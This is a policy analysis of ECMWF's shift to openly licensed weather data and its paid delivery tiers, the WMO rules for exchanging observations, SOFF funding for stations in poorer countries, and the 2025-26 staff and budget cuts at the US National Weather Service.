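Losses were smaller than forecast every year, so ECMWF finished the move a year early. On 1 October 2025 it dropped the information cost and put its entire real-time catalogue under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires users only to credit the source.

ECMWF points out in its distribution rules that an open licence does not make access free. Its forecasting systems produce more than 400 terabytes a day, far more than it could send to everyone who asked, so it offers part of the catalogue as a free download and charges for delivering the rest.

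ECMWF's free data began in 2022 with a grid of about 44 kilometres and less than a terabyte a day. ECMWF later refined the grid to about 28 kilometres, fine enough to start a regional forecasting model, and planned to refine it again from 2026 to about 9 kilometres, the full resolution of its physics-based model. Free users also had to wait an hour longer than paying customers until ECMWF removed the delay in October 2025. ECMWF still chooses which variables are free, with the World Meteorological Organization's data exchange policy as the minimum.

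Paying customers choose between four levels of service:

| Tier | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Basic | Delivery on ECMWF's schedule, a limited number of changes to the order each year, support in office hours |
| Bronze | The same, plus support at any hour and a backup delivery system |
| Silver | The same, plus a direct interface to the service and requests outside the standard schedule |
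| Gold | Full control over the order at any time, access to the archive, and delivery before the scheduled release |

Customers pay extra for volume, up to a limit of eight terabytes a day. When ECMWF introduced early delivery in 2024, it estimated that this would save Gold customers 15 to 45 minutes on average. That makes little difference to a farmer planning next week's harvest, but a power trader who learns half an hour before everyone else that North Sea winds are about to drop can buy electricity before the price rises.

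Non-commercial researchers can apply for a waiver of the charges. ECMWF refuses waivers that would distort competition or help to develop a commercial service. Weather services in the World Meteorological Organization pay half price.

The licence no longer protects this income. A Gold customer could legally republish everything it receives, which would have been a serious breach under the old rules. Pidduck and colleagues found little large-scale resale in the first months. Most redistributors convert the data into more convenient formats or build tools for retrieving small pieces. To compete with ECMWF's own service, a reseller would need delivery systems as fast and reliable as a national weather service's, and it would be selling data that customers could get from the original source. ECMWF also saves the staff time it used to spend deciding whether a product was retrievable.

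Pidduck and colleagues say that service charges reflect the marginal cost of reliable delivery, but also that they pay for new investment and help sustain the forecasts for all users. A charge that covered only marginal cost would leave nothing for the forecasts. ECMWF doesn't break its costs down by product or tier, so outsiders can't tell how much of each fee pays for delivery and how much supports the rest of the centre. Some customers have argued that if the data are free, the service should cost less. ECMWF has resisted, arguing that its member states would have to make up the difference.

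The tiers charge AI companies for the data they need to run a model, but hardly at all for the data they need to train one. Training isn't urgent, so a developer that wants several years of ECMWF's forecasts can collect them from the free service over weeks, and ERA5 costs nothing. The same company may well pay once it starts selling forecasts, because it then depends on ECMWF every day and needs each new estimate of the atmosphere quickly and without interruptions.

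### The first six months

More than 480 organisations that had been paying for data moved to the new system. Fewer than 25 ended their relationship with ECMWF, and more than 93 percent kept a paid agreement. Many used what they saved on data charges to pay for a higher tier, and new sign-ups accelerated in the first three months of 2026. Downloads from ECMWF's own free service rose from 980 terabytes a month before the switch to 1,301 in December 2025. Earlier, when it announced the early finish, ECMWF had reported that the number of high-volume users paying for a service had grown 46 percent since 2020.

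These results cover October 2025 to March 2026. Service contracts usually last a year, so if renewal dates were spread evenly, about half the contracts would not yet have come up for renewal. A customer who had decided to leave could still count as staying. Pidduck and colleagues acknowledge this and say that two or three full rounds of renewals would be a better test.

The paper also counts customers instead of euros. Suppose a company paid the maximum €47,500 for data in 2024 and €10,000 for delivery, then moved to a service package costing €20,000. It would count as a retained customer with a better service, but ECMWF's income from it would have fallen by 65 percent. The delivery and package prices are invented, but the €47,500 is real, and every company that paid it stopped doing so in October 2025. Pidduck and colleagues write that revenue held up better than projected, but they don't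 publish the amounts and promise figures in euros later. The 93 percent shows that customers value the service, but it is weak evidence of how much income ECMWF has kept.

The added costs are also unknown, because ECMWF's accounting can't attribute to the open service the extra servers and user support that more downloads require. The extra income may or may not offset these costs.

Doing better than forecast is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ECMWF prepared the forecasts itself and showed them to the governments that would have to cover any loss. A careful manager would rather warn of a large loss and report a small one than the reverse. Pidduck and colleagues instead attribute the errors to a lack of precedent, which meant ECMWF could only guess how customers would behave. Both explanations may be true, but the same error every year suggests that ECMWF learned too little from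 its earlier forecasts.

No one modelled what would have happened without the change. Data prices had been falling for years before the switch, so some customers would have stayed under any plan, and the boom in AI and energy trading would probably have brought in others. All six authors are current or former ECMWF employees, and one, Florence Rabier, was its director-general when it adopted the policy. They acknowledge these problems and call their paper an early report, not proof that the model will last. The switch does not appear to have driven customers away in its first half-year, but its effect on ECMWF's budget is still unknown.

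### 480 customers or 800

Bloomberg reported more than 800 commercial licensees in 2024, which seems inconsistent with the 480 organisations that moved to the new system a year later. It also reported an average payment of about €36,000 a year. At that average, 800 licensees would have paid ECMWF €28.8 million (about £25 million), twice the £12.6 million of sales income in its accounts. The 480 organisations would have paid €17.3 million (about £15 million), which is much closer to that income.

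So the average probably applies to a group about as large as the one Pidduck and colleagues counted. The other 320 or so licensees may have held cheaper licences, such as those for archive data. Some may have bought ECMWF data from a national weather service, since member states could also issue licences, and those payments may not appear in ECMWF's accounts.

If the missing 320 were paying customers who had left before the count began, only 57 percent of the original 800 would have stayed. That would contradict the paper's statement that more than 93 percent of previously paying organisations kept an agreement, and the accounts don't support it either. The gap more likely comes from different ways of counting licences.

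### Cloud companies carry much of the traffic

ECMWF shares the job of serving its free data with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which each host a copy, known as a mirror, that anyone can download from. Of the mirrors with published figures, Amazon's now delivers the most data. In 2024 it delivered about 18 terabytes a day, or roughly 550 a month, according to Kuilman and colleagues. Pidduck and colleagues give an average of about 1,230 terabytes a month for 2025 and more than 1,850 in February 2026. Microsoft's mirror peaked at 130 to 150 terabytes a month in 2023. These figures don't include Google's traffic.

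ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 9.6 petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of downloads from its own free portal that year, and Amazon's average implies nearly 15 more. The free total is therefore about 24 petabytes, not counting the Copernicus data store that serves ERA5, compared with the 19.8 petabytes that ECMWF delivered to member states and paying customers.

The cloud companies charge users nothing for these downloads, hoping that people who come for the data will rent computers and storage to work on them. At an assumed retail price of five cents a gigabyte, Amazon's traffic in February 2026 would have been worth about $92,000. Over a year that would be about $1.1 million, or roughly 7 percent of what ECMWF earned from sales in 2024. The real cost to Amazon is surely lower, but the mirrors spare ECMWF a growing bill. They are a contribution in kind from three companies that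 also develop AI, and no contract commits those companies to keep the forecasts themselves running.

The mirrors are the cheapest way to deliver the data, but they also leave ECMWF with less information about its users. ECMWF doesn't learn from them where users are, so it can't show its funders which countries benefit or easily predict demand. This makes it harder for ECMWF to justify its budget each year. Kuilman and colleagues had already worried that unregistered users would neither give feedback nor credit the source.

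### Free AI forecasts could undercut the paid tiers

A Gold customer pays largely for speed, reliability and support. AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, gives customers less reason to pay because it produces forecasts earlier in the day than the physics-based model. According to ECMWF, its medium-range errors are also typically 5 to 15 percent smaller for most variables. A trader who used to pay to get the physics-based forecast half an hour early might do better with a free AIFS forecast.

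It is not entirely clear whether the early AIFS forecast is free. Pidduck and colleagues describe early access as a premium feature for paying customers in one passage, but say in another that everyone gets the forecast as soon as it is ready. If ECMWF charged for early access, it could keep some income, but other users would wait longer for the product that open data was supposed to spread.

ECMWF could not withhold the AIFS model itself, because it is open source. A company can run AIFS on its own computers and needs only the initial conditions, so it has less data to buy. GraphCast works in a similar way, and the 40 snapshots in its ten-day forecast take about 20 times as much data to download as the two it starts from. A customer that switches from buying forecasts to making them could move down several volume bands while using ECMWF's work as much as before.

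Some customers will still need the physics-based model because it uses a finer grid than AIFS (9 kilometres against 31) and represents interactions between the atmosphere and the ocean that AIFS does not yet cover. Customers who run AIFS themselves may also pay for quick, dependable delivery of the initial conditions. Pidduck and colleagues say that the tension has not yet become a significant problem. But ECMWF cannot control the terms on which Google and others offer competing forecasts, and better AI models would make the 9-kilometre grid less of an advantage.

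This would be an unusual case of the lost-sales kind of drain, because the public centre would be losing sales to its own model, AIFS, which it built for its member states and deliberately gave away. If ECMWF had kept AIFS closed to protect its income, customers could have turned to the companies' models instead.

### Where paid delivery may not work

Pidduck and colleagues expect their approach to work best where customers care about speed and reliability, make money from real-time access, and have few alternatives. Weather forecasts fit this description unusually well. A forecast loses almost all its value once the day it covers has passed, so customers who want forecasts on time have to keep paying. ECMWF opened its archive early in the transition, and Venuti and colleagues reported that this and the other first steps increased use without reducing revenue from data charges.

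Other public data keep their value for years. A company that trains a model on protein structures or encyclopedia articles gains little from receiving them half an hour sooner, and it may not need a new copy for months. A database's operator could still sell technical support or a convenient connection, but a competent engineer could often replace either.

ECMWF also had less to lose than some producers. Sales were under a tenth of its revenue throughout the transition, and its member states have supported it under an international convention since 1975. Losing half its customers would have strained its budget but not threatened its survival. An agency that pays for half its staff from data sales would face a greater risk, and would need its government to commit replacement funding before it gave up the income.

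## The international exchange of weather observations

ECMWF can estimate today's weather only because weather services and satellite agencies around the world send it their measurements, mostly free of charge. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states and territories, sets the rules for this exchange. Its rules place substantial obligations on governments but almost none on companies.

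### Why every forecast needs other countries' observations

A weather system moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly 1,000 kilometres a day. A five-day forecast for Paris therefore depends on the atmosphere near the east coast of Canada today, which French weather stations can't measure. Longer forecasts need observations from the whole globe.

WMO (2021) compares the starting state of a forecast to a jigsaw puzzle of 1,000 pieces, with 100 in the United States, 200 in Russia, 50 in South Africa and one or two in Singapore. Nobody can see the picture until all the pieces are in one place. Russia contributes far more than Singapore for the same picture, but both gain because even Russia's 200 pieces are too few to make a forecast.

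New weather observations help most where there are few to begin with. SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), from the UN fund that pays poorer countries to observe the weather, describes ECMWF experiments in which adding weather stations and balloons in data-poor regions cut forecast errors by more than 30 percent in Africa and by up to 20 percent in the Pacific islands. These are best cases for short-range forecasts in the same regions. SOFF's governing committee has asked for further work on forecasts one to five days ahead and on AI models. Bormann, Healy and colleagues (2026), in *Building tomorrow's weather and climate observing systems*, note that a new observation can also improve longer-range forecasts far away, but the evidence that a station in Chad improves forecasts in Germany is weaker.

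### The data dispute of the 1990s

Weather services exchanged observations freely for more than a century. Zillman (2019), in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40*, dates the trouble with this arrangement to the mid-1980s, when several governments began to run public services commercially. He represented Australia at WMO for 25 years and became WMO president in 1995, so he took part in the events he describes.

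The American weather service gave its data to anyone for no more than the cost of copying, and a private forecasting industry grew up around the data. Several European services had to earn part of their budgets, so they sold data and tailored forecasts. A joint body called ECOMET devised a standard unit for pricing their data, and ECMWF also used this unit in its licences, according to *From Licensing to Open Access*.

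To see why the two approaches clashed, suppose the French weather service had kept sending all its observations abroad for free. An American company could have used them to sell forecasts to French farmers, competing with the service that had paid for the stations. This drain through lost sales was possible decades before AI companies existed. The French service could have protected its income by sending less abroad, but that would have made other countries' forecasts worse, and its own too if those countries did the same.

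By the early 1990s weather services were restricting the data they sent each other, and Zillman writes that WMO was close to an "international data war". A working group proposed several compromises, but none won enough support. At the 1995 congress, where all members meet, a subgroup negotiated late into the night for weeks and produced a single draft. The congress adopted it on 21 June without further discussion.

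WMO's *Resolution 40* divided weather data into two categories. Members "shall" share essential data, those needed to protect life and property, without charge. They "should" also share additional data, but may restrict their commercial re-export from the receiving country or economic bloc. Researchers and teachers get both free for non-commercial work. The minimum list of essential data, in an annex to the resolution, is fairly coarse. It is meant to describe the atmosphere at a scale of about 200 kilometres every 6 to 12 hours.

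Under these terms the American company could use France's additional data at home but might not be allowed to resell them in Europe. The Europeans could still sell some of their data, while a minimum set remained free to everyone. The resolution also recognised every government's right to choose what it shares, which made it easier to accept but harder to enforce.

The guidelines that accompany the resolution, as reprinted by the publisher Tudor Rose, restricted forecasts less than the data behind them. National services could export products from global models regardless of any conditions on the original data, unless a buyer could easily retrieve the additional data from a product. ECMWF's old licence also distinguished between retrievable and non-retrievable services. The guideline did not cover companies, but the same reasoning would leave an AI model's forecasts free of conditions, since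 nobody can recover a particular station's readings from them.

### The rules since 2021

Resolution 40 lasted until October 2021, when the WMO replaced it with a Unified Data Policy (WMO, 2021). The policy also covers water, climate, oceans, ice, atmospheric composition and space weather. It divides data into core data, which members must share without charge or conditions, and recommended data, to which they may attach conditions through licences.

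Resolution 40 dealt mainly with exchange between national weather services. Under the new guidelines, members should also give companies and universities the same free access to core data as public bodies. Governments can still decide how much they share, but the policy includes a warning that the exchange can't last "without reciprocity".

WMO's technical regulations, not the policy itself, oblige countries to take measurements, above all through the Global Basic Observing Network. As quoted by EUCOS, the European services' joint observing programme, the rule is that members must run surface stations no more than about 200 kilometres apart that report pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, rain and, where relevant, snow depth every hour. WMO recommends a spacing of 100 kilometres. The network also includes upper-air stations, which launch weather balloons.

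At a spacing of 200 kilometres, each station covers 40,000 square kilometres. Madagascar, with about 590,000, therefore needs around 15 stations. Many poorer countries fall far short, as the available figures show:

| Where | Measure | Share meeting the standard |
|---|---|---:|
| Least developed countries and small island states | Required surface stations | 9% |
| Least developed countries and small island states | Required upper-air stations | 13% |
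| Pacific islands | Surface stations | about 10% |
| Africa | Stations that sent all 12 monthly climate reports in 2023 | 23% |

The first three rows come from SOFF's 2026 report, which relies on a WMO baseline, so they may miss recent improvements. The African figure comes from GCOS, the Global Climate Observing System, and measures a less demanding kind of reporting, since a station can send a monthly summary without reporting every hour. That figure fell from 30 percent in 2022. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, SOFF counts only seven surface stations that report at all.

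### Paying poorer countries to observe

The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) began work in July 2022. An experienced weather service first helps a country identify gaps in its observations and draw up a plan. SOFF then pays for new or repaired stations and for training. Once the stations are running, SOFF plans to pay about 75 percent of average operating costs each year if WMO finds that the data are reaching other countries. These annual payments matter because a donated station can stop working when its spare parts run out.

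SOFF's report gives the pledges and the need, and the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives the money received and spent.

| SOFF's finances | Million US dollars |
|---|---:|
| Pledges by April 2026 | 152.5 |
| Deposits by the end of 2025 | 133.4 |
| Transfers to the agencies that run the projects | 88.7 |
| Spending by those agencies | 42.2 |
| Extra need by 2027, for 27 more countries | 150 |
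| Further need to close the remaining gap | 200 |
| Yearly need to sustain the work in all 77 countries | 50 |

Donors have pledged about 30 percent of the roughly $500 million that SOFF needs for installation, which excludes yearly costs. The 77 countries are the least developed countries and small island states. At the UN climate talks in November 2026, UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3* (2026) also encouraged SOFF to take on ocean observations and consider helping other developing countries, both of which would add to the cost.

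SOFF had $46.3 million at the end of 2025, but it had already promised $27 million of this to projects under way. In February 2026 it approved nearly $19.5 million more for five countries, roughly the amount that was left. It had postponed three of those countries' requests a year earlier because it lacked the money.

Building has been slower than fundraising. By the end of 2025, SOFF had installed or repaired three of the 55 surface stations and none of the three upper-air stations planned for its first period, which now runs to June 2027. No station had yet received the yearly payments. SOFF describes progress on infrastructure as mostly on track, which may be true of the current schedule but is generous given the results. Some of the delays were hard to foresee. In the Solomon Islands, crews had to deal with unexploded bombs from the Second World War, and in Mozambique a 15-metre building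 cast a shadow over a planned site.

WMO's *World's first impact bond on weather and climate data opens for contributions* (2025) announced a plan to raise $200 million up front from investors. Donors would cover the cost over a longer period, with their contributions tied to independently verified results. WMO hoped to raise the money by the end of 2026. In its report covering the period to April, SOFF mentioned a first contribution from a philanthropic partner and said it was still exploring which legal body would issue the bonds.

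### Who pays for data that everyone uses

European countries spend about €3 billion to €3.5 billion a year on public satellites and related infrastructure for observing the Earth, according to Bormann and colleagues. SOFF needs less than 2 percent of that each year. ECMWF's member states also pay for forecasts used well beyond Europe, and Pidduck and her co-authors acknowledge that this raises questions of fairness, since some users live in countries that contribute nothing to ECMWF's budget.

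They also acknowledge that ECMWF in turn relies on observations from other countries and operators, many of them free. If Europe charged other countries for forecasts, they could reasonably charge for their observations. Money is also a poor measure of what each side contributes. SOFF reports that one balloon launched over the Pacific improves forecasts far more than one over Europe, where many are already launched.

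Weather observation can be very expensive for a small country. SOFF has approved about $11 million for Kiribati, a Pacific state with around 130,000 people, or roughly $85 per person. Few governments would spend that much on measurements that mainly help others. Sharing the cost makes more sense, and European governments pay much of SOFF's share. Norway is the largest donor, with $29 million in pledges, more than twice the American total. Britain and Germany send expert advisers but are not among the 12 donors.

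Poorer countries also need usable forecasts in return. In June 2024 ECMWF's member states voted to waive service charges for non-commercial use by national weather services and humanitarian organisations, with all WMO members to benefit by 2027, according to the Climate Centre's *Early warnings for all a step closer after key vote* (2024). Before the vote they saw a study of Cyclone Freddy, which killed hundreds of people in Malawi in 2023. With ECMWF's newer model, Malawi's forecasters could have issued their highest rainfall warning for two badly affected areas three days ahead. ECMWF's *Supporting national meteorological and hydrological services* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it had made a forecast dataset developed through SOFF free to all WMO members.

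### The exchange and Ostrom's eight principles

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) sets out eight principles for lasting commons. In the weather exchange, rules about contributions matter more than limits on use, because nobody can overuse it as they might a fishery. The exchange can fail only if members stop contributing or can't afford to.

In a lasting commons, people know what the resource is and who may use it. WMO has a clear list of members and defines core data, but its members deliberately chose not to limit who may use that data. Even companies that have never contributed may take it. The 1995 rules did let a country restrict resale of its additional data.

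Ostrom's second principle is that rules should suit local conditions and keep costs in proportion to benefits. The 200-kilometre rule fits this principle poorly because it sets duties by land area. It requires about 15 stations in Madagascar and one in Switzerland, though Switzerland's economy is roughly fifty times as large. Forecasts are also less accurate in poorer countries. SOFF exists to correct this mismatch, but its present pledges are enough to correct only part of it.

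WMO does much better on collective choice, meaning that those who live under the rules can help change them. Every member state can take part in the congress. The names of countries, including Japan, Canada, Peru, Indonesia and Senegal, still appear in square brackets next to wording changes in the approved text of the 2021 policy.

Monitoring is probably the exchange's strongest point. Ostrom found that the monitors in lasting commons were often users themselves, or answered to them. ECMWF, which needs the observations, built a public tool with WMO that shows each day which stations report on time. On the map for pressure readings, compliant stations are green, those that report too little are orange or red, and those that report nothing are black. WMO has since developed a separate app for checking compliance, which it presented to members in June 2026 (Rivaben, 2026, *Webinar on GBON Implementation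 and Compliance Status, and the GBON Compliance App*). The weakness is WMO's own budget. Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* reports staff cuts and uncertainty about 2027.

Countries face few consequences for red and black dots. The communities Ostrom studied punished rule-breakers mildly at first and more severely if they persisted, but WMO has no comparable penalties. This is true for rich members too, including the United States, whose weather service launched fewer balloons after staff cuts in 2025. In 2023 WMO's congress "urged" members to pay attention to the denser recommended spacing (WMO, 2023). Losing SOFF's planned yearly payments would be a mild sanction for a station that stopped reporting, but only in countries that receive SOFF money.

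Members of lasting commons can also settle disputes quickly and cheaply, but the 1990s dispute took years and nearly ended in failure. Zillman adds that fear of reopening the argument discouraged the negotiators from trying to put the principle of free exchange into WMO's founding convention, so the rules still rest on resolutions that a later congress can replace.

The seventh principle is that outside authorities let the group make its own rules. Although the organisation's members are governments, their weather services answer to finance ministries that may care little about the exchange. Resolution 40 noted that some members required their services to become more commercial, and this pressure from inside the member states nearly broke the exchange.

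Ostrom found that large commons work in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones, and the weather exchange fits this pattern well. National services run the stations, regional associations support and monitor them, and the global congress sets common standards. Regional groups such as ECMWF pool money for work that their members could not easily do alone.

### Where AI companies fall

A company such as Google mostly uses the exchange indirectly. Rwanda's weather service reports its readings, ECMWF combines them with millions of others into a starting state, and Google's model forecasts from that state. Google doesn't need to deal with Rwanda. It is not a WMO member and has no vote, and the rules on observing and sharing bind only governments.

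The 2021 guidelines suggest only that companies "consider reciprocal approaches to data sharing, where economically justified". Rwanda couldn't demand more for its core data, because members have agreed to attach no conditions. WMO strongly encourages users to credit their sources, but readings that have passed through ECMWF's system rarely carry a station's name. All this is unpaid use rather than drain, since Rwanda's stations cost the same whether or not Google makes forecasts.

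The case for binding companies to contribute rests on fairness and competition. States receive the world's observations on the understanding that they will share their own, but companies receive them without that obligation. Companies also have little reason to pay for stations that help their rivals unless the rivals must pay too. Ten companies could cover SOFF's $50 million a year with $5 million each, about the cash that Google gave Ai2 for its climate model. SOFF already invites businesses to contribute, but its 12 donors are 11 governments and a Nordic development fund.

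Governments could instead require companies to supply observations. Many phones contain pressure sensors, and WMO already expects more data from connected devices. But phones are scarce in the oceans and deserts where the gaps are widest. A duty to hand over data would also fall heavily on companies that sell balloon or satellite observations, which already add to the supply. Governments would do better to buy these companies' data with a licence to share them worldwide, as WMO's guidelines suggest. The price would have to be higher, since one sale could replace many.

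Companies could also contribute by sharing their models. In the presentation *What would it take?*, Skålin, Kristiansen and colleagues at Norway's weather service and ECMWF call for AI forecasting systems with open models, weights, tools and training data. They are testing this approach in Malawi, whose weather service is to run an open model itself. Requiring similar openness from companies would help poorer weather services, but it would not fund any observing stations.

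Any of these duties would be hard to enforce. WMO can't bind companies, so each government would have to pass its own law, and a developer in a country without one could still download the same starting states from ECMWF's cloud mirrors. Conditions on the data themselves would also contradict the definition of core data, so members would have to rewrite the policy or move observations into the recommended category, where other countries could lose free use of them.

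The greater danger is that governments would start to see their observations as something to sell. If AI companies paid for access to the pool, a country with hundreds of stations might reasonably ask for a share and hold back data until it got one. WMO's rules allow this, and its neighbours might follow. The temptation already exists. In 2021, WMO answered several questions for its members, including "Data are our main asset, why should we open them to everybody?" The November 2026 draft from the climate talks encouraged open access "while recognizing data sovereignty". The countries with the fewest stations, which depend most on everyone else's, would probably lose the most.

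Doing nothing carries a similar risk, because governments might withhold data if foreign companies earned large sums from forecasts based on their stations and paid nothing in return. There is little evidence on how likely this is. The best precedent is the crisis of the 1990s, which began when public services tried to earn money from their data, and free-riding companies were only part of that problem.

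This favours payments that are not tied to access. A government could tax companies that sell forecasts and pass the money to SOFF, while every observation stayed free. Charging through ECMWF's paid delivery would be simpler, but a 5 percent surcharge on its 2024 sales would have raised only about £630,000, less than 2 percent of what SOFF needs each year.

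## The US National Weather Service and the push to privatise forecasting

Bauer and colleagues warn that cheap forecasting models could weaken support for the public system the models depend on. The United States offers a way to test this. The National Weather Service lost about 15 percent of its staff in 2025, while companies were releasing models that rival public ones. The service belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which also runs the country's weather satellites and much of its climate research. If politicians cut the service because companies now forecast well, that would be the loss of support Bauer and colleagues describe. The timing alone doesn't show this, because some American politicians wanted a smaller Weather Service long before AI forecasting.

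### Earlier attempts to shrink the service

In April 2005 Rick Santorum, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, introduced the National Weather Services Duties Act. The bill's text, published by beSpacific (2005), would have barred the National Weather Service from offering any product that "is or could be provided by the private sector", except severe-weather forecasts and warnings that protect life and property. Pennsylvania had at least 14 commercial weather companies, including AccuWeather. AccuWeather's executive vice-president, Barry Myers, complained in ABC News' *Storm Brewing Over Weather Service Access* (2005) that "we also have to compete with the government". In Soundings' *Proponents say the National Weather Service shouldn't be competing* (2005), he said the bill would benefit boaters as well as his industry. Opponents objected that taxpayers had already paid for the information.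 The bill never became law.

The words "could be" in Santorum's bill would matter much more today, because several companies can now produce their own global forecasts, while few could in 2005. Under that wording, a good commercial AI model might have been enough to stop the Weather Service from publishing routine forecasts.

Project 2025, a policy programme that conservative groups led by the Heritage Foundation wrote for the next Republican president, said in 2023 that the service "should fully commercialize its forecasting operations" and concentrate on gathering data. It argued that companies could do NOAA's work "likely at lower cost and higher quality" (quoted in Econbrowser's *Envisaging Milton under Trump 2.0*, 2024). It also called NOAA a main part of "the climate change alarm industry", according to PolitiFact.

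Project 2025's evidence that private forecasts were more reliable was an AccuWeather press release, Gizmodo (2024) found. AccuWeather's chief executive, Steven Smith, replied that the company had never suggested full commercialisation and that Project 2025 had used it as an example without permission. AccuWeather says it supports separate roles for government, companies and universities. A Project 2025 spokeswoman told The Columbian that commercialising was different from privatising, and that the public would not necessarily have to pay for forecasts.

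Project 2025 would have kept the observations public because companies rely on them. They are the part of the service that companies would find hardest to replace. But voters see forecasts and warnings, not temperature readings, so an agency that only collected data for companies would probably find it harder to defend its budget.

### Staff losses and missing balloons

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 12,441 NOAA employees at the end of 2024 and 9,984 a year later, a fall of 20 percent. EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026) reports these figures and 2,526 departures during the year, which imply that NOAA hired only about 70 people. The Weather Service lost 564 of its 4,369 employees between January and April 2025, by the Commerce Department's count, and some offices could no longer provide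 24-hour coverage. The administration dismissed some staff and offered others money to leave. The Weather Service employees' union told ABC News that the service already had more than 600 vacancies at the start of 2025.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026) shows a smaller fall, from over 12,200 full-time posts in fiscal 2024 to just over 11,000 in fiscal 2026. It counts posts across a budget year in NOAA's two main accounts, while the auditors counted people on a particular date.

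Staff shortages soon reduced the number of weather balloon launches. Staff at 92 American sites normally release a balloon every 12 hours, carrying a radiosonde that measures temperature, humidity and wind as it rises. By March 2025 NOAA had suspended all launches at Kotzebue in Alaska, Omaha and Rapid City and was cutting other sites to one launch a day, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*. In April Mike Hopkins warned users in *Temporary Reduction of Radiosonde Observations* (2025) that other sites might follow because of "staffing limitations or operational priorities". By late June about ten sites had stopped some or all of their launches.

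In 2026 many National Weather Service sites in the centre and west of the country released their morning weather balloons hours late. *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, by the former government meteorologist Alan Gerard (2026), describes months of morning maps with large blank areas from the Great Plains westward. The blank areas filled in on 1 November, after the service ordered its offices back to the standard schedule. Gaps in Alaska continued, and Gerard thinks these also harm winter forecasts for the rest of North America.

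The service has been hiring again. It took on more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists in six months and had offered jobs to another 206 people, according to *Storm Season Is Here and the National Weather Service Is Short-Handed* (Dance, Jones and Graff, 2026). Many recruits are beginners, so staff numbers will probably recover before the level of experience does. Elsewhere in NOAA, the administration closed a climate information site. Former employees have built a replacement, as *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (Neuman, 2026) reported in June.

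### The budgets

For fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, the White House proposed closing NOAA's research office, which runs the agency's laboratories. Congress refused, but moved some of the office's programmes to the Weather Service. It also gave every NOAA office more than the White House had requested. The White House proposed the closure again for fiscal 2027. The table uses figures from the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

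| Million US dollars | 2024 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| National Weather Service | 1,356 | 1,464 | 1,504 |
| Satellites and their data | 1,800 | 1,666 | 1,576 |
| Research office | 738 | 649 | 0 |
| Ocean service | 911 | 843 | 363 |
| Fisheries service | 1,271 | 1,298 | 768 |

The committee also reports a $162 million cut for satellites, but the 5.4 percent it gives beside that figure matches the $90 million difference in the table.

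The Weather Service's budget rose by 8 percent between 2024 and 2026, so Congress did not cause the staff losses by withholding money. Some of the increase came with programmes transferred from the research office. The combined budget of the Weather Service and the research office grew by only 0.9 percent, less than inflation. Satellite funding was 7 percent lower than in 2024, although it tends to rise and fall as each generation is built and launched.

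For 2027 the White House requested nearly $5.0 billion for NOAA's two main accounts. The House appropriations committee approved nearly $6.5 billion, about 1 percent less than in 2026. In November 2026 the Senate's appropriators released a draft that also rejected the closure and kept funding flat or slightly higher (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). A temporary law continued the 2026 rates until 11 December. Republicans controlled both houses when their committees drew up these bills. The White House itself asked for a small increase for the Weather Service, so these figures show little sign of a general loss of support for public forecasting.

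### Whether AI was a reason for the cuts

NOAA gave organisational reasons for closing the research office. In its 2026 request, quoted in Balanced Weather's *BalancedWx Special*, it said the aim was to "streamline program management and focus on NOAA's weather mission". In the 2027 request, it added that research should be closer to operations. The White House also said the cuts would target climate work, according to E&E News' *Proposed NOAA cuts get bipartisan pushback*.

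NOAA's leaders described AI as an improvement to the public service. In March 2026, Taylor Jordan, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a House subcommittee that NOAA's new AI models were faster and more accurate and used a fraction of the computing power (*Written Testimony of Taylor Jordan*, 2026). NOAA combines one of them with its physics-based ensemble. The next month, Neil Jacobs, who runs NOAA, defended the 2027 budget request and mentioned AI only as a way to make the "ocean economy" more efficient (*Written Testimony of Dr. Neil Jacobs*, 2026).

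The 2027 request involves private companies more directly in its satellite budget, where it would save $47.8 million by simplifying and automating operations and relying more on the private sector, starting with a contractor to handle data from one series of satellites. Even if all of that saving came from using private companies, it would be only about 4 percent of the proposed $1.1 billion cut to NOAA's appropriations. The request also cuts $8.3 million from the Weather Service's high-performance computing. AI models might justify this cut because they need so little computing, but the committee's summary doesn't mention that reason.

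Officials needn't state every motive in these documents, so good private forecasts may have made the cuts easier to contemplate. That is less likely given that the administration also sought large cuts at the National Science Foundation, which funds research and doesn't forecast the weather. The Government Accountability Office also found that many federal agencies had reduced their recently hired staff on presidential instructions, so NOAA would probably have lost people even if GraphCast had never existed. NOAA's inflation-adjusted funding had already peaked in 2018, before AI weather models could compete with physics-based ones.

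The cuts may have slowed the public service's own use of AI. One interviewee told Inside Climate News that some of the dismissed newcomers understood machine learning and would have helped develop the next generation of models. Brookings' *How politics is weakening America's weather service* (2025) likewise argues that the service needs AI but that the cuts undermined the research behind it. If so, NOAA could fall behind the companies, which would make the case for replacing it with them look stronger.

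### How much the missing observations mattered

AI models start from the same observations as physics-based ones, so fewer balloon launches could harm both. In *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season*, Dineen (2026) reports that a Weather Service spokesperson said NOAA's model performance "shows no evidence of degradation". Launches had fallen by about 10 percent by June 2025, when the meteorologist Cliff Mass (2025), in *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?*, found no decline in the service's forecast scores. For example, its five-day rain forecasts scored better in March 2025 than in March 2024.

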